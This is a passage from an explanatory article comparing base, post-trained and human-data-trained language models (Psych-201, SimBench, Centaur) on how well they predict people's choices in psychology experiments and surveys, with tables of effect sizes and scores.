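A model that gave each key 50% would score 0.69. The 99% model does worse, even though it favored the right key four times out of five, because the penalty for its one confident mistake is so large.

Binz and colleagues compared pairs of models using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if a base model averages 0.60, its tuned version averages 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.30, d is 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.1. They calculated d separately for each experiment and averaged the results.

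### Small losses in almost every pair

The tested models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The table shows how much worse the tuned models did than their base models.

| Type of post-training | Average loss (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests | 0.11 |
| Reasoning training | 0.14 |
| Vision training, which adds the ability to process images | 0.07 |

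Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these losses are very small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model was worse than a random score from the base model about 54% of the time. The losses are more notable for their consistency than their size, since they appeared in all three families and with every type of training.

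The gap between base and tuned models has grown over time. The average loss for instruction-tuned Qwen models, relative to their base models, was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the tuned models may have improved more slowly rather than become worse.

Tuned models did worse in every area of psychology, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people use and understand language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from human text, and that reasoning training then replaces these with correct answers. This explanation is close to the idea that tuned models give idealized answers.

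The losses in psycholinguistics fit that idea less well. Some of these experiments, such as the word test, have correct answers, but others ask for the first word that comes to mind, which has no ideal answer. The researchers' explanation for these losses is that base models are models of human language and post-training gives them another objective. Idealization also doesn't easily explain the vision models' results, since the ability to process images has little to do with being correct, selfish or kind, though these models may also have gone through other kinds of post-training.

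### More than overconfidence

Post-training might only have made the models more confident, without changing which response they rate as most likely. In the word example, the 99% model scores much worse than the 90% model, yet both favor the same key every time. If that were the only effect, the tuned models' top choice would match the person's actual response as often as the base models' top choice does.

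Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments where people chose from a fixed set of options, and the tuned models picked the right response less often. Post-training must therefore have changed which response some models gave the highest probability, so overconfidence can't be the only cause.

The test doesn't show how much of the loss comes from overconfidence. A finer test would flatten each tuned model's probabilities until they fit people's answers as well as possible, then measure the remaining gap. Lower accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the change. The answer a tuned model now rates most likely could be the correct one, a kinder one, or just a bad guess.

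The prompt format doesn't explain the loss either. The main results use plain transcripts, without the chat markup usually used with models trained for conversation. When the researchers added that markup, the instruction-tuned models did even worse, especially in the Qwen3 family.

### Personal details and individual predictions

Psych-201 also contains information about many participants, so Binz and colleagues could test whether a persona prompt helps a model predict a particular person's behavior. They put the persona interview before the transcript. The interview included basic details such as age and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers.

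The interview made almost no difference to the models' predictions. Its effect ranged from d = −0.02 (slightly worse predictions) for a small tuned Llama model to d = 0.02 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. The effect was just as weak in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behavior.

One likely reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses. When a model has fifty of someone's choices to work from, their age may add little useful information. Personal details could matter more for the first response in a session, or for a digital twin built without data from similar tasks. In Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins, though, even hundreds of earlier answers hardly improved accuracy.

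The SimBench benchmark tests how well models predict the share of people choosing each option. Hu and colleagues used it to compare predictions for whole populations with predictions for specific groups on the same questions. The five best models all did worse on the groups. Scores fell by 9.9 points on average for groups defined by how religious they were, but only by 1.2 points for gender and 1.5 for age. These drops are probably worst cases, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most.

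### Where tuning helps

The SimBench results are more favorable to tuned models. Of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tuned model, scored highest at 40.8, which means its predictions were about 41% of the way from an equal split to people's real answers. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 15.9.

The effect of tuning depended on the size of the model:

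| Model | Base score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |

The benefit of tuning also depended on how much people agreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with *normalized entropy*, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the options. The benefit disappeared at about 0.8, and base models did better only above that. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76% to 24%.

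Hu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.942 between disagreement and the benefit of tuning. They sorted the questions into 25 groups by level of disagreement and used the average of each group, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual questions.

They also used a statistical model to try to separate two effects of tuning. Less varied predictions lowered tuned models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while everything else about tuning, probably including a better grasp of instructions, raised them by 6.46. The net gain was 4.72 points.

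However, the gain of 6.46 points also reflects a difference in method, since only the tuned models wrote out percentages. When Hu and colleagues read the tuned models' next-word probabilities instead, as they did for the base models, every tuned model did much worse, and many scored far below zero. This explains much of the apparent conflict between SimBench and Psych-201. Post-training seems to make a model's next-word probabilities a worse guide to how people answer, but a large tuned model can still estimate people's answers fairly well when asked for percentages.

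All five of the best models still did worse than an equal split at predicting how funny people found jokes, how they resolved dilemmas about self-driving cars, and whether they agreed with manipulative, "Machiavellian" statements. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from expressing views that people disapprove of. That could explain the result for the Machiavellian statements, but it less obviously explains the one for jokes. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so not every unflattering view is hard to predict.

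### Are more capable models worse at simulating people?

The studies of simulated students suggested a "curse of hyperaccuracy", in which a more capable model finds it harder to make human mistakes. SimBench points the other way. Hu and colleagues compared eight models' scores with their results on five other tests:

| Test | Correlation with SimBench score |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 0.939 |
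| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.862 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.786 |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences between chatbots) | 0.708 |
| OTIS AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.479 |

Models with more knowledge predicted people better, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model a worse simulator. With only eight models, the exact correlations are unreliable. By a standard calculation, the true correlation with knowledge could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99, and the one with mathematics from −0.3 to 0.9.

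The two findings may also come from different tasks. A model playing a weak student has to give wrong answers itself, but to do well on SimBench it has to estimate how many people will choose each answer, and knowing the right one probably helps with that.

More reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could think first, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned for longer. Step-by-step prompts lowered GPT-4.1's score slightly and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning poorly matches people's quick judgments. Yet on one collection of gambles, thinking raised Claude's score from 5.5 to 15.8.

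### How the choice of measure affects the result

Psych-201 appears to contradict Shapira and colleagues' finding that tuned models usually predict choices between lotteries better than base models do, but the two studies measured different things. For lotteries, Shapira and colleagues correlated a model's predictions with the share of people who chose each option. A model scores well on this measure if it puts the lotteries in the right order, and being too confident hardly lowers its score. Binz and colleagues scored each individual response with negative log-likelihood, which penalizes misplaced confidence heavily.

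An invented example with three pairs of gambles, each with an option A and an option B, shows how much this matters. The percentages are the share of people who choose A and the models' predictions of that share.

| | People | Base model | Tuned model, next-word probabilities | Tuned model, written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 70% | 55% | 98% | 65% |
| Second pair | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
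| Third pair | 30% | 50% | 2% | 35% |
| Correlation (higher is better) | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | | 0.69 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| SimBench score (higher is better) | | −12.5 | −40 | 75 |

The tuned model's next-word probabilities correlate perfectly with people's choices but score worst on the other two measures. In the first pair, the model gives B a probability of 2%, although 30% of people choose it. When the same model writes out cautious percentages, it scores best or ties for best on every measure.

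SimBench has a real case that looks similar, because it includes gambles from the collection that Liu and colleagues used. In their study, GPT-4o's predictions after reasoning had a correlation of about 0.6 with people's choices. SimBench's five best models scored between −18 and 16 on its gambles, so some did worse than an equal split. Most of these models are different from the ones Liu and colleagues tested, but a respectable correlation is compatible with a poor SimBench score. An equal split is also hard to beat when people are closely divided, as they often are over gambles.

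The difference in measures is probably only part of the explanation. The tuned models in Psych-201 also picked people's actual responses less often, which overconfidence doesn't affect. The kind of task may matter as well. Shapira and colleagues used single choices between lotteries with stated odds, while many Psych-201 experiments are long sessions in which people learn from experience. Tuned models also lost their advantage in the strategic games once there was a history to follow. Scoring the same lotteries in both ways would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody appears to have done this.

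### Training a model on human choices

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and a different group of colleagues had trained on data from the 160 experiments in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On new tasks from Psych-201, Binz and colleagues found that this training improved predictions by an average d of 0.28, twice the loss from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.5.

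Centaur also scored higher than its base model on SimBench, 8.5 compared with 1.2, but the ordinary tuned version of Llama scored 16.6. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur, like a base model, did better on questions where people disagreed, while the ordinary tuned model did better where they agreed. Among the 8-billion-parameter versions, the one trained on human choices scored 14.5, compared with 4.1 for the base model and −0.2 for the ordinary tuned model.

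In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen base models on Psych-101 and found that a model of this kind can be much smaller than Centaur. Their models ranged from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur if training adjusted enough of them. Training in the standard setup lowered this model's negative log-likelihood from 0.731 to 0.528. A model 23 times larger improved the result by only another 0.019.

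Model size mattered much more when Oh and Gobet tested the models on 18 Psych-201 experiments that weren't in the training data, and the larger models did clearly better. All fourteen trained models beat the study's strongest untrained model, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. Small models seem to learn mainly how people behave in the experiments the models were trained on.

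Critics have argued that models like Centaur take shortcuts, predicting the next choice from the pattern of earlier ones without using the details of the task. Oh and Gobet tested this by removing parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When vague phrases such as "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they received, predictions fell below chance. The models therefore use those details, although the vague phrases were unlike anything in their training, which may have made the drop larger.

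The order of earlier trials had little effect on the trained models' predictions unless the trials depended on one another. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and each trial was independent of the others. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the predictions. Shuffling did change them in another experiment, where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer.

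Predicting behavior well is different from explaining it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines whether Centaur could be a step toward a unified theory of human thought, and recommends looking closely at the training data before interpreting such a model's success. Oh and Gobet also reject the idea that their models are theories of the mind, and propose using them to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much a theory could improve. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a related use, in which researchers refine a simple, understandable model of a task until it predicts people's behavior almost as well as Centaur does.

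Oh and Gobet found that this kind of training weakened some of the models' unrelated abilities, so a model trained to predict people may be a worse assistant. Researchers can't use Psych-101 or Psych-201 to test whether a model has learned what a particular person is like, because neither dataset follows the same person across experiments.
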